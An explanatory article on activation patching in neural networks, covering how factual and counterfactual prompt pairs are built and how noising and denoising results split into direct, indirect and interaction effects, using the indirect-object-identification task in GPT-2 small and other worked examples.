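# Separating Interacting Effects with Counterfactual Interventions on Neural Network Activations

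## How activations are changed to find causes inside a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of calculations, and anyone who has the network can read every intermediate number. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that uses those numbers to work out how a network produces a particular behaviour. Much of its evidence comes from interventions, in which researchers run the network, overwrite some of the intermediate numbers, let the rest of the computation proceed and measure how the output changes. If the output changes, the overwritten part had some causal role in producing it. The size of that role is harder to determine, because the effect of changing one part often depends on what the other parts are doing.

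The reasoning comes from epidemiology, where mediation analysis separates the effect of a treatment that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, from the effect that does not. In a standard example, a drug gives patients headaches, the patients take aspirin, and the aspirin itself affects the disease. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, trace the measures of direct and indirect effect to Robins and Greenland in 1992 and Judea Pearl in 2001. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied these measures to language models, with neurons and attention heads as the mediators. Networks suit this analysis much better than patients do, because researchers can run a network on the same sentence under any intervention they choose but cannot observe the same patient both with and without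 the drug.

### A transformer as a running sum

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which starts as an embedding that encodes the token and its position. In each layer, parts of the network compute something from this vector and add the result back to it. The vector, as it changes from layer to layer, is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives an equation in which the stream at any depth equals the initial embedding plus everything that earlier parts have added. The equation is approximate because it leaves out the rescaling between layers, an omission that will matter below.

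Attention heads, one of the two kinds of component that write to the stream, move information between tokens. A head computes a query vector for the current token, and a key vector and a value vector for that token and each earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the larger the attention weight on that key's token. The weights lie between zero and one and sum to one. The head multiplies each value vector by its attention weight, adds up the results, multiplies the sum by a fixed matrix and writes the result to the stream. For example, if a head puts a weight of 0.6 on "Mary", the sum includes 0.6 times the value vector for "Mary".

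The other components that write to the stream are the multilayer perceptrons, or MLP layers, which work on one token position at a time. Each neuron in an MLP layer computes a single number from the stream and uses it to scale its own vector, which is the same for every input. The layer's output is essentially the sum of these scaled vectors. *Weight Patching* (2026) therefore treats both single neurons and attention heads as units that each add their own vector to the stream.

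An activation is any number or vector that the network computes for a particular input, whereas its parameters are fixed by training. A component is a part of the network whose output a researcher can replace. It can be an attention head, an MLP layer, a neuron, or a learned feature, which is a direction among the activations found by a separate training procedure. A coefficient is a number that multiplies a vector inside the network. Attention weights and neuron activations are coefficients, and so is the strength with which a researcher adds a steering vector (a vector meant to push the output in a chosen direction) to the residual stream. Distinguishing a coefficient from the vector it multiplies is useful because an experiment can change one while holding the other fixed.

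After the last layer, the network normalises the stream and converts it into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability. To measure a behaviour, researchers commonly use the logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer. The subtraction cancels anything that raises both logits equally. For example, if the two answers are "Mary" and "John", a component that raises the logits of all names equally doesn't change the logit difference. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends this measure partly because it can also detect components that make the right answer less likely.

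### From correlation to intervention

Before interventions became common, researchers usually studied activations by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from them. If the probe predicts well, the activations contain information about the property, but the network may not use it. For example, an activation that records whether "Mary" occurs in the sentence will correlate with the answer "Mary" over many sentences, because both depend on the same input. This correlation will appear even if no later layer uses the activation.

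*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports an experiment on a simple synthetic task whose results suggest that models encode properties incidentally, although models with less capacity were less prone to do so. A complex probe may also itself infer features that the network does not use, a risk that the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) discusses.

An intervention breaks the tie between the activation and the input. In its simplest form, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define it, an intervention replaces the rule that computes a variable with a constant. Everything downstream of the variable then runs as usual on the new value. If the output stays the same for every value that the variable could plausibly take, the network was not using it in that setting, however well a probe can read it. (In that setting only: a second component may stand ready to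 do the same job.)

Ablation is meant to remove the information a component carries by replacing its output, and the result depends on the replacement. Zeros are a poor choice because later layers may rely on the component's average output as a constant offset. Using the component's average output over many inputs avoids this problem. The average removes whatever varies between those inputs, such as which name a head outputs, and keeps what they share, such as the fact that the output is a name.

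Activation patching is more selective still, taking the replacement from a run on another, matched input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. Then the researcher runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one component's activation with the saved one, lets the run finish and records how far the scores have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every component shows where the model handles the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead locate the components that track the language, and might not affect the recall of the city. The measured effect therefore always depends on the replacement used. The prompt on which the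 behaviour occurs is called the factual input, and the matched prompt is called the counterfactual input. Choosing the counterfactual input is a large part of designing the experiment.

### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

Much of what researchers know about interacting components comes from one task in one small model. The model is GPT-2 small, released in 2019, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. In the task, called indirect object identification (IOI), the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 sentences, the model scored the correct name above the other name 99.3% of the time, and the correct name's logit was higher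 by 3.56 on average.

That measure is lenient because it leaves out every other word in the vocabulary, and the right name received an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), one of the more recent works to use IOI as a test case, reports an accuracy of 79.7%, presumably because it counts a prompt as correct only when the right name is the most probable next word.

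One simple way to solve the task is to find the names in the sentence, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads that together roughly follow this procedure, and sorted them into seven groups. The table describes these groups for the example sentence.

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about each token to the position after it, so that "went" carries a trace of the first "John" |
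| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and write down where it stood |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", use the trace to attend to "went", and so signal the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the final word, pick up this signal and lower the name movers' attention to "John" (S stands for subject) |
| Name mover heads | 3 | At the final word, attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output |
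| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Matter little in the intact model, but take over the copying when the name movers are gone |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Attend to names as the name movers do, but push their scores down |

Some heads don't fit their groups neatly. One duplicate-token head and two induction heads have indistinct attention patterns, and only four of the eight backup heads closely resemble name movers. Heads are named by layer and number, both counted from zero, so L9H9, one of the three name movers, is head 9 in layer 9.

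The evidence for the name movers is strong. On average, they put an attention weight of 0.59 on the right name. When Wang and colleagues simulated full attention to a name, that name was among the head's top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. If the model relies on detecting duplicate names, repeating the right name should also make it err more often. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the share of prompts on which the model ranked the wrong name above the right one rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the share was 0.4%.

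The circuit does less well as a complete explanation. With all other heads ablated, its 26 heads keep 87% of the original logit difference. But a search for difficult cases found sets of heads whose removal from both the circuit and the full model left their logit differences as much as 3.09 apart, which is most of the original 3.56. Wang and colleagues also deliberately left the MLP layers out of their explanation.

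### Why separate effects do not add up

If the logits were a plain sum of what the components write, separating the components' effects would be fairly easy. If changing one head lowered the logit difference by 1 and changing another lowered it by 2, changing both would lower it by 3. The residual stream is such a sum, or nearly so, but later layers apply three operations to it that are not additive.

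S-inhibition heads influence the attention weights of the name movers, and those weights multiply the values that carry the name. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a name mover puts a weight of 0.6 on "Mary", and the value for "Mary" would add 5 to the logit difference at full weight. The head then contributes 3. Halving either the weight or the value reduces the contribution by 1.5. Halving both reduces it by 2.25, to 0.75, whereas adding the two separate effects would give a reduction of 3.

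Transformers also use layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size before it enters a component, and again before the logits are computed. A component that adds a large vector to the stream therefore shrinks the contributions of all the others, and removing it makes them larger. Attention weights affect each other in a similar way because they sum to one, so any weight taken from "John" has to go to other tokens.

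Neurons also apply thresholds. A neuron in GPT-2 outputs almost nothing when its input is well below zero and roughly the input itself when it is well above. If a neuron needs input from two attention heads to activate, ablating either head switches it off and ablating both has no further effect, so the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects. If two heads each suppress a neuron strongly enough to keep it off alone, ablating only one changes nothing, but ablating both switches the neuron on. Heimersheim and Nanda compare arrangements like these to AND and OR logic gates.

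*Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats a medical example of the same pattern from Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and then attacks a disease together with it. Neither the drug nor the activated protein works alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the treatment works.

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did the IOI task well when they ablated any single MLP layer other than the first, but could not do it at all when they ablated all the MLP layers after the first together. Someone who had tested those layers only one at a time would have concluded that they hardly mattered. Knocking out all three name movers also had a surprisingly small effect, lowering the logit difference by only 5%.

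The problem also affects experiments on a single component. When a researcher patches one head, the rest of the stream still carries activations from the original input. Later layers combine the head's patched output with these activations, which are called the head's bypass. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the head's resulting score partly reflects what the bypass carried, and they propose measuring and interpreting that part. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) made a similar argument in epidemiology. In *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, they observed that statisticians often treat the interaction between a treatment and its mediator as a nuisance, and argued that it can carry important clinical information.

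## Building factual and counterfactual input pairs

In an activation-patching experiment, the factual and counterfactual prompts each supply one of the two values the patched component can take and one of the two states its bypass can be in. Any effect the researcher measures, including an interaction, is therefore an effect of the difference between the prompts.

### Making a pair

The researcher chooses the property to change, then keeps everything else as similar as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives this rule for patching in general and uses induction heads as an example. The factual prompt contains the tokens A B and later ends in A, so the model should predict B. The counterfactual prompt changes the earlier A, so the final A has nothing to match.

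Some counterfactual prompts substitute another value for the property, and others remove it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) pairs "Rome is the capital of" with "Paris is the capital of" and lists the same possible answers after both, so each prompt has a definite answer. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) removes a relation. Its factual prompt gives examples of opposites (hot and cold, big and small) and asks for the opposite of "clean". The counterfactual prompt replaces "hot" and "big" with "house" and "eagle", so the examples no longer follow a rule, but it keeps the layout, the second word of each example and the question. The logit difference between the two answers should change sign between prompts when the property is substituted, but only shrink towards zero when it is removed.

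The prompts also have to line up token by token, because patching normally copies an activation from a position in one run to the same position in the other. If the tokenizer stores one name as a single token and splits another into two, the longer name shifts every later word by one position. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), therefore uses only names that form a single token in all the models tested. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda assembled 145 pairs of factual statements with equal token counts and different answers. For addition and subtraction, they used no number above 250, because the tokenizer splits large numbers. The school science questions in *MIB* have no common template, so Mueller and colleagues changed only the order or the labels of the answer options.

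Researchers can patch in either direction. Noising means running the factual input and patching in counterfactual activations, and denoising means running the counterfactual input and patching in factual activations. For denoising, they often report the share of the gap between the two prompts that the patch restores:

restored share = (score after patching − counterfactual score) / (factual score − counterfactual score)

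For example, if the logit difference is 3 on the factual prompt and −3 on the counterfactual prompt, a patch that raises it from −3 to 0 restores half the gap. But if the logit differences are 3 and 2.9, a chance shift of 0.1 counts as a full restoration. Researchers therefore have to check how the model answers both prompts before patching. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, keeps a pair only if the factual score is positive and exceeds the counterfactual score by more than 0.5.

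Filters can also be too strict. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, studied how models pick up a rule from examples in the prompt. Earlier work on the same task kept only pairs for which the model gave both right answers a probability of at least 0.9. With fewer than four examples, two of Wessel's three models rarely reached that level even when they answered correctly, so Wessel required only that the right answer be the most probable token. Even with this looser filter, one condition of a side experiment had just four pairs left. Filtering for correct answers also limits the conclusions to prompts that the model gets right.

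Finally, the researcher fixes which counterfactual prompt goes with each factual prompt. Mueller and colleagues publish this mapping with their data because, they argue, the counterfactual largely defines the task. If the counterfactual replaces a name in an IOI sentence with a random one, the experiment measures how the model prefers the right name to a random name, which is a different task from producing the right name. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) makes the same point about multiple-choice questions. A single pair is rarely enough, however carefully built. Vaidvanathan and colleagues restored single heads of the IOI circuit on 1,000 pairs, and for 22 of the 26 heads the standard deviation across pairs was larger than the average effect.

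### What the two prompts have in common

Patching changes the output only if the component's activation differs between the two runs. If a head outputs the same vector on both prompts, the patch overwrites that vector with itself, and the effect is zero on any measure. For example, a head that signals "a name comes next" will behave the same way on any two prompts that both call for a name. An effect of zero therefore means that the component doesn't carry the difference between the prompts, though it may still be essential to the behaviour.

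Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the two runs are identical before the first token that differs, and patching activations there has no effect. For example, if a pair changes only the second "John" in the IOI sentence, patching cannot reveal what the previous-token heads do at "went", which comes earlier.

Random pairing can hide a mechanism in the same way. Suppose a component records only whether the ones digits of an addition produce a carry. In about half of randomly chosen pairs of two-digit sums, both sums carry or neither does, so patching the component has no effect. Mueller and colleagues warn that naive sampling can miss crucial cases, and they provide arithmetic pairs that deliberately change the carry, such as 17 + 25, which carries, and 30 + 47, which does not. If patching an activation from the second sum into the first changes the model's answer from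 42 to 32, this is evidence that the activation holds the carry.

### Name swaps and unrelated names in the IOI task

Researchers have tried many counterfactuals for the IOI task. *MIB* alone supplies eight for each sentence. The table adapts five of these to the example "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and adds the pABC design, which replaces the original names with three unrelated ones.

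| Change | Counterfactual prompt | Right answer | What both prompts share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the second "John" for "Mary" | When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | John | The two names in their places, and the fact that one recurs |
| Exchange the first two names | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | The answer, and which name recurs |
| Make both changes | When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | John | The place where the recurring name first stood |
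| Use two new names in the same pattern | When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave a drink to | Alice | The place where the recurring name first stood |
| Replace only the third name | When Mary and John went to the store, Carol gave a drink to | None | Both candidate names, but no recurring name |
| Replace all three names (pABC) | When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to | None | Only the words around the names |

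The name swap in the first row produces another ordinary IOI sentence. Both prompts repeat one name, but they differ in which name it is and where it first appears. The swap can therefore reveal heads that carry this information to the end of the sentence and heads that use it to choose a name. It hides components that signal only that some name has been repeated, because that signal is present in both prompts. Zhang and Nanda denoised single heads with this swap and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. Using the logit difference as their metric, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads and both negative name movers, but only one of the three name movers.

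The pABC design removes the repetition as well as the names. Wang and colleagues devised it when they first described the circuit, and it makes it possible to detect the early heads that find the repeated name. Vaidvanathan and colleagues noised each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads with activations from pABC prompts and ranked the heads by how much this lowered the logit difference. All nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads ranked in the top 26, with the induction head L5H5 second. With swapped names, the same procedure would have left all four induction heads out of the top 26. Interactions are also larger under pABC, because the prompts in each pair differ more.

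Which heads a pair exposes also depends on the direction of patching. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues denoised the same pABC pairs, eight of those nine early heads dropped out of the top 26. The pABC prompt contains no repeated name, so the later heads cannot use a restored signal about one.

A design between these two can isolate a small set of heads. Zhang and Nanda replaced the first two names with random ones and left the second "John" in place. Measured by logit difference, denoising then detected all three name movers, both negative name movers, and no other heads. This is probably because a name mover's factual output contains "Mary", so patching it in supplies the answer directly. An S-inhibition head's factual output only carries information about which name the name movers should avoid, and this counterfactual prompt has no "Mary" for them to copy.

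The name swap changes both which name recurs and where it stood, and the second and third rows of the table separate these two changes. Varying such factors independently takes more than one pair. The label "ABC" can also mislead, because *MIB* uses it for a design that replaces only the third name, while pABC changes all three. The *MIB* version keeps "Mary" and "John" in the prompt, so both candidates are still available to a name mover.

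### Number, pronoun and year pairs

Other tasks permit smaller changes. In pairs for subject-verb agreement, a single word changes between singular and plural, such as "the author" to "the authors", and the verb should change with it. Both prompts share all the context that leads the model to produce a verb. In their study of gender bias, Vig and colleagues changed "she" to "he" and kept the rest of the sentence the same.

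The "greater than" task, which Michael Hanna and colleagues introduced in 2023, has prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17". The model should continue with a number above 45. The counterfactual prompt replaces 45 with 01, which removes this constraint without adding another, since almost any two digits can then follow. Because there is no single right answer, Zhang and Nanda compared the total logits of the endings above 45 with those of the endings below it. Both prompts contain the same century and call for a year, so swapping the activations of a component that only copies "17" or only recognises a date has no effect. As in the IOI task, the tokenizer limits which prompts can be used, and Zhang and Nanda kept only years that it splits into two pairs of digits.

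Data that already comes in pairs can be convenient. Reward models, which score how good a response is, are trained on preferred and rejected responses to the same prompt. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying these models, uses those responses directly as factual and counterfactual inputs. But the two responses may differ in length, tone and content at once, so we can't tell from a patching effect which of these properties the component carries.

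### Other replacement values

Without a counterfactual prompt, researchers can replace an activation with zeros, which *reward-lens* offers for such cases, or with an average activation. The average is usually closer to normal activations than zeros are, but it may still be a value that no input produces. If a head writes one vector for "Mary" and another for "John", the average of the two may not correspond to any name.

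The average has another drawback for separating interactions. Wang and colleagues used the average over pABC prompts in their knockouts, but Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that this average doesn't correspond to any single prompt. The researcher therefore has no single counterfactual input on which to run the rest of the network, so the interaction between a component and its bypass is undefined.

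An "optimal" ablation uses a fixed vector that researchers train to reduce the model's performance as little as possible. Like the average, this vector is the same for every prompt. Counterfactual activations depend on the prompt, and their main advantage is that the component really takes those values on some input. The patched state as a whole may still be unnatural, since the inserted activation may be inconsistent with the model's other activations.

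Mueller and colleagues compared the circuits found using three of these replacements. They scored each connection with attribution patching, a fast approximation to patching connections one at a time, and kept the highest-scoring ones. They then measured how far circuits of different sizes departed from the full model's behaviour, where zero is best. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the results were 0.03 for counterfactual activations, 0.29 for averages and 0.30 for optimal ablations. In the larger Gemma-2 2B, they were 0.06 for counterfactual activations and 0.25 for averages.

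The comparison favours counterfactual activations partly because the final test also used them to replace everything outside the circuit, as Mueller and colleagues acknowledge. They trained one model to contain a known IOI circuit. In that model, average activations recovered the true connections slightly better than counterfactual activations did, scoring 0.78 against 0.73, where 1 is perfect. So the first set of numbers overstates the evidence that counterfactual activations find more accurate circuits.

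### Gaussian noise and token replacement

A researcher can also add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key words, run the network on this corrupted input, and then restore one component at a time from the factual run. Kevin Meng and colleagues used this method in 2022 to argue that models recall facts in their early and middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject. The method needs no second prompt, so the researcher doesn't have to match tokens between prompts.

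In 2023, when there was little consensus on how to corrupt inputs, Zhang and Nanda compared noise with token replacement, which swaps the key word for a similar one. For factual recall, they used GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, and their 145 matched pairs, using each prompt once as the factual input and once as the counterfactual. They restored the MLP layers at the last subject token, five adjacent layers at a time. The effect of restoration peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly noticeable with token replacement. When they varied the number of layers restored, the peak with noise was two to five times as high as with token replacement.

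Token replacement sometimes gives sharper peaks than noise, so noise does not always exaggerate. In GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, token replacement gave sharper peaks for addition and subtraction, by up to a factor of four, and the two methods nearly agreed for multiplication. On the "greater than" task, the methods identified largely different heads. Four of the heads found by token replacement also appeared in earlier, more detailed studies of the task, while the results under noise were erratic.

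Zhang and Nanda found some indication of why the methods disagree in the IOI task. The name movers normally put more than half of their attention on the correct name, and after a name swap, which reverses the names' roles, they put more than half on the other name. With noise on the second "John", they split their attention between "Mary" (0.26) and "John" (0.21). Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference under the name swap (a restored share of 1.04), but only about half of it under noise (0.49). Noise also made L0H10, a head that normally helps detect the repeated name, look harmful.

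Zhang and Nanda took this as tentative evidence that noise disrupts the model's mechanisms as well as removing information. They recommended replacing tokens, and using noise only when no suitable word exists or the tokens can't be aligned. Their experiments covered only denoising, in models of up to six billion parameters. The results show that the corruption method can determine which component appears to matter. Unnatural replacements can also distort effects in other ways.

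### Fixed pairs in the MIB benchmark

*MIB* standardises the choice of pairs by supplying counterfactual inputs with every example. It covers IOI, arithmetic, a simple multiple-choice task about colours and the school science questions. For finding circuits in IOI, it tests all methods with the design that replaces only the third name.

The benchmark's other track tests claims about what an activation represents, so its input pairs have to distinguish between rival hypotheses. Suppose a question offers four colours under the letters A to D, and the right colour is fourth, so the answer is D. In the counterfactual version, the right colour is third and the letters are E, Z, F and L, so the answer is F. The researcher patches an activation from the second run into the first. If the activation holds the position of the right answer, the model should answer C, the third letter in the original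 list. If it holds the answer letter, the model should answer F. A pair that changed only the position would predict C under both hypotheses. For this track, Mueller and colleagues discard any example on which the model answers the original or a counterfactual prompt wrongly.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an open competition that kept the fixed pairs. The competition included only combinations of model and task with at least 75% accuracy, and entries were scored on private test data. Three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits. One team noticed that the effect of some connections changed sign between samples of the same task, so it repeatedly resampled the training data and dropped the connections whose sign was unstable. This step and two other changes to how the team selected connections together roughly matched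 the strongest existing methods on most tasks. On the multiple-choice task in Llama 3.1, however, the team's circuits departed much further from the model (0.45, compared with 0.14 or less).

Testing every method on the same input pairs makes the methods comparable, but it doesn't make the pairs suitable for every question. A method that does well on the benchmark has found the components that carry the differences the benchmark's designers chose to build into the pairs.

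### Control donors

Even with a well-matched pair, it can be unclear what a successful patch transferred. Wessel's study shows how additional donors, the runs that supply the activations, can help settle this. The models saw three-word examples, made of arbitrary words, that followed one of two rules. Under ABA the third word repeats the first, and under ABB it repeats the second. The models then had to supply the third word for a new pair.

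To find heads that carry the rule, Wessel used pairs with different rules and the same answer. For example, an ABA prompt might end in "sun moon" and its ABB partner in "moon sun", so the answer to both is "sun". If a head from the ABA run carries only the answer, patching it into the ABB run changes nothing. If it carries the rule, the model should switch to "moon", which is the answer to neither prompt.

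Wessel also patched activations from prompts with ten examples into prompts with only one. The prompts differ in length, so Wessel matched positions by their role, such as the final token of the prompt. In Gemma 2-2B, patching all the heads of the proposed circuit raised accuracy on ABA from 17% to 88%. But the ten-example prompts contained the same example words as the one-example prompts, so the heads might have transferred something about those words.

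The shuffled-token donor tests this possibility by keeping the same rule and number of examples but using entirely different words, so any improvement that remains must come from information that does not depend on the words. For the heads that apply the rule, the matched donor raised Gemma's accuracy from 17% to 71%, and the shuffled donor raised it to 54%, about 69% of the matched donor's improvement. In Llama 3.1-8B, both donors raised accuracy from 60% to 83%. The heads in Llama therefore seem to carry the rule in a form almost independent of the words, while in Gemma that form seems partly tied to them.

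A second control keeps the matched donor but changes which heads are patched. Wessel patched an equal number of randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit, because overwriting that many activations might change the answer regardless of which heads were patched. *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise recommends patching unrelated states as a control. Patching the random heads lowered Gemma's accuracy to 9% but raised Llama's from 60% to 67%. Patching the whole circuit raised Llama's accuracy to 95%, so a small part of that improvement may not be specific to the circuit.

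These controls can rule out explanations for an effect, but they can't reveal a head whose effect didn't appear in the original pairs. Gemma reached 99% with ten examples of its own, compared with 88% after patching. Wessel suspects that the missing heads work the same way for both rules, so they didn't show up in pairs that differ only in the rule.

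## Splitting a total effect with four runs of the network

Noising and denoising the same component can give quite different scores on the same pair of prompts. The difference between the two scores is the interaction between the component and its bypass. A researcher can compute it from four runs: one ordinary run on each prompt and one patched run in each direction. The same runs also show how much of the total effect the component and its bypass each produce alone.

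### The four outputs

Let a be the factual input, a' the counterfactual input, and M the component, with M(a) its activation on the factual input. Y is the output measure, usually the logit difference.

| Output | How to compute it | State of the component | State of the bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y(a) | Run the network on the factual input and save M(a) | Factual | Factual |
| Y(a') | Run the network on the counterfactual input and save M(a') | Counterfactual | Counterfactual |
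| Y(a', M(a)) | Run the network on the counterfactual input, but overwrite the component's activation with M(a) (denoising) | Factual | Counterfactual |
| Y(a, M(a')) | Run the network on the factual input, but overwrite the component's activation with M(a') (noising) | Counterfactual | Factual |

The two ordinary runs can be reused for every component, but each component needs its own two patched runs. Scoring all 144 heads of GPT-2 small therefore takes 290 runs per prompt pair.

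Vaidvanathan and colleagues define the bypass of an attention head as the residual stream that enters the head's layer plus the outputs of the other heads in that layer. For an MLP layer, the bypass is the residual stream just before the layer adds its own output. In some models, such as the Pythia family, the heads and the MLP of a layer read the same input in parallel, so a head's bypass also includes that MLP's output. Later layers receive only the sum of the component's output and the bypass, so the outputs of the four runs are values of a single function of these two quantities.

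Components in later layers recompute their activations in every run, so the measured effect includes their response. For example, the effect of an S-inhibition head includes what the name movers do with its signal. The effect of the bypass likewise passes through many other components, although epidemiologists would call it a "direct" effect.

### The decomposition

The total effect is the change in the output when the whole input changes:

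TE = Y(a) − Y(a')

The pure indirect effect comes from changing only the component, and the pure direct effect from changing only the bypass. Both start from the counterfactual run:

PIE = Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a')

PDE = Y(a, M(a')) − Y(a')

If the component and the bypass acted independently, PIE and PDE would add up to TE. The interaction is the amount by which they fail to do so:

INT = TE − PIE − PDE = Y(a) − Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')

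Moving the terms around gives TE = PIE + PDE + INT.

Noising starts from the factual run instead and measures how much the output falls when the component alone changes to its counterfactual activation:

NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a'))

Subtracting PIE from NIE leaves the four terms of INT, so NIE = PIE + INT. A noising score therefore includes the whole interaction, which a denoising score excludes.

Both equations follow from cancelling terms, so they hold for any network, component and output measure. A researcher therefore learns nothing about the network by checking that they hold. Finding the size and sign of INT requires running the experiment.

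Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 on the factual prompt and −1.0 on the counterfactual prompt. Denoising a head raises it from −1.0 to 0.5, and noising the same head lowers it from 3.0 to 2.2. Then:

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| TE | 3.0 − (−1.0) | 4.0 |
| PIE | 0.5 − (−1.0) | 1.5 |
| PDE | 2.2 − (−1.0) | 3.2 |
| INT | 3.0 − 0.5 − 2.2 + (−1.0) | −0.7 |
| NIE | 3.0 − 2.2 | 0.8 |

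The head alone moves the output by 1.5 and the bypass alone moves it by 3.2. Together they move it by 4.0, which is 0.7 less than the sum. Denoising only the head restores 37.5% of the total effect, while noising only the head removes 20% of it. Both numbers are correct, and the gap between them is the size of the interaction as a share of the total effect.

The interaction is symmetric between the head and the bypass. The head's effect is 1.5 when the bypass is counterfactual and 0.8 when it is factual, a difference of −0.7. The bypass's effect is 3.2 when the head is counterfactual and 2.5 when it is factual, also a difference of −0.7. Exchanging the labels of the two prompts doesn't change INT either, but it turns noising into denoising, so PIE and NIE swap values and change sign.

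The equations contain only additions and subtractions, so they also hold for averages over many prompt pairs. But an average INT near zero can hide an interaction between a component and its bypass, because large positive values on some pairs can cancel large negative values on others. The spread of INT over pairs is therefore worth checking before concluding that the two don't interact.

### Why noising and denoising disagree

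Heimersheim and Nanda explain the disagreement with a hypothetical circuit in which components A and B feed into C, and only C affects the output. All three are on for the factual prompt and off for the counterfactual prompt.

In the AND circuit, C turns on only if both A and B are on. Denoising A has no effect, because B is still off. Noising A turns C off, because C needs both. In the OR circuit, C turns on if either A or B is on. Here denoising A restores the output by itself, while noising A has no effect because B keeps C on. If the output is 1 when C is on and 0 when C is off, the four runs give these values:

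| Component patched | Y(a) | Y(a') | Denoised | Noised | PIE | PDE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A in the AND circuit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| A in the OR circuit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| C in either circuit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the AND circuit, the interaction is the entire total effect, since neither A nor its bypass can do anything alone. The same is true of the drug in *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates*, which works only together with the protein it activates. In the OR circuit, the node and its bypass can each produce the whole effect alone, so PIE and PDE add up to twice the total, and INT is −1 to correct for the double counting. C has no interaction because nothing reaches the output except through C, so both directions of patching detect C.

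Heimersheim and Nanda say that denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, whereas noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. In the AND circuit, A is necessary but not sufficient, so a search by denoising would find C but miss A and B. In the OR circuit, A is sufficient but not necessary, so a search by noising would miss A and B. A researcher who doesn't yet know which circuit is present therefore has good reason to run both searches.

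Real components rarely behave as neatly as logic gates. The head in the worked example has an INT of −0.7 and a total effect of 4.0, so it resembles a weak version of the OR case, in which the head and its bypass partly duplicate each other. The negative sign alone doesn't establish duplication, because layer normalisation can also make INT negative. A large contribution from the bypass shrinks the head's contribution even if the two carry unrelated information.

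The interaction also depends on the prompt pair. Heimersheim and Nanda give another toy example, in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score of "Prize" when both words are present there. If the counterfactual prompt consists of two random words, denoising the head does nothing, because "Peace" is missing. Noising the head breaks the behaviour, so its INT is +1, as in the AND circuit. If the counterfactual prompt replaces only "Nobel", "Peace" is present in both runs and denoising the head restores the answer. PIE and NIE are then both 1, and INT is zero. The head has the same function in both experiments, but INT differs because only the first prompt pair also changes "Peace".

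The example also shows why denoising can make a circuit look smaller than it is. Restoring the neuron's activation restores the answer even when the head's activation is not restored, because the saved neuron activation comes from a factual run and already includes the effects of earlier steps, including the head's.

### Where the quantities come from, and what they are called

In 1992 Robins and Greenland distinguished "pure" from "total" versions of the direct and indirect effects. A pure effect holds the other factor in its untreated state, and a total effect holds it in its treated state. Judea Pearl used the word "natural" for these effects in 2001. In 2013 Tyler VanderWeele separated the interaction from both effects with a three-way decomposition into the pure indirect effect (PIE), the pure direct effect (PDE) and the mediated interaction (INT).

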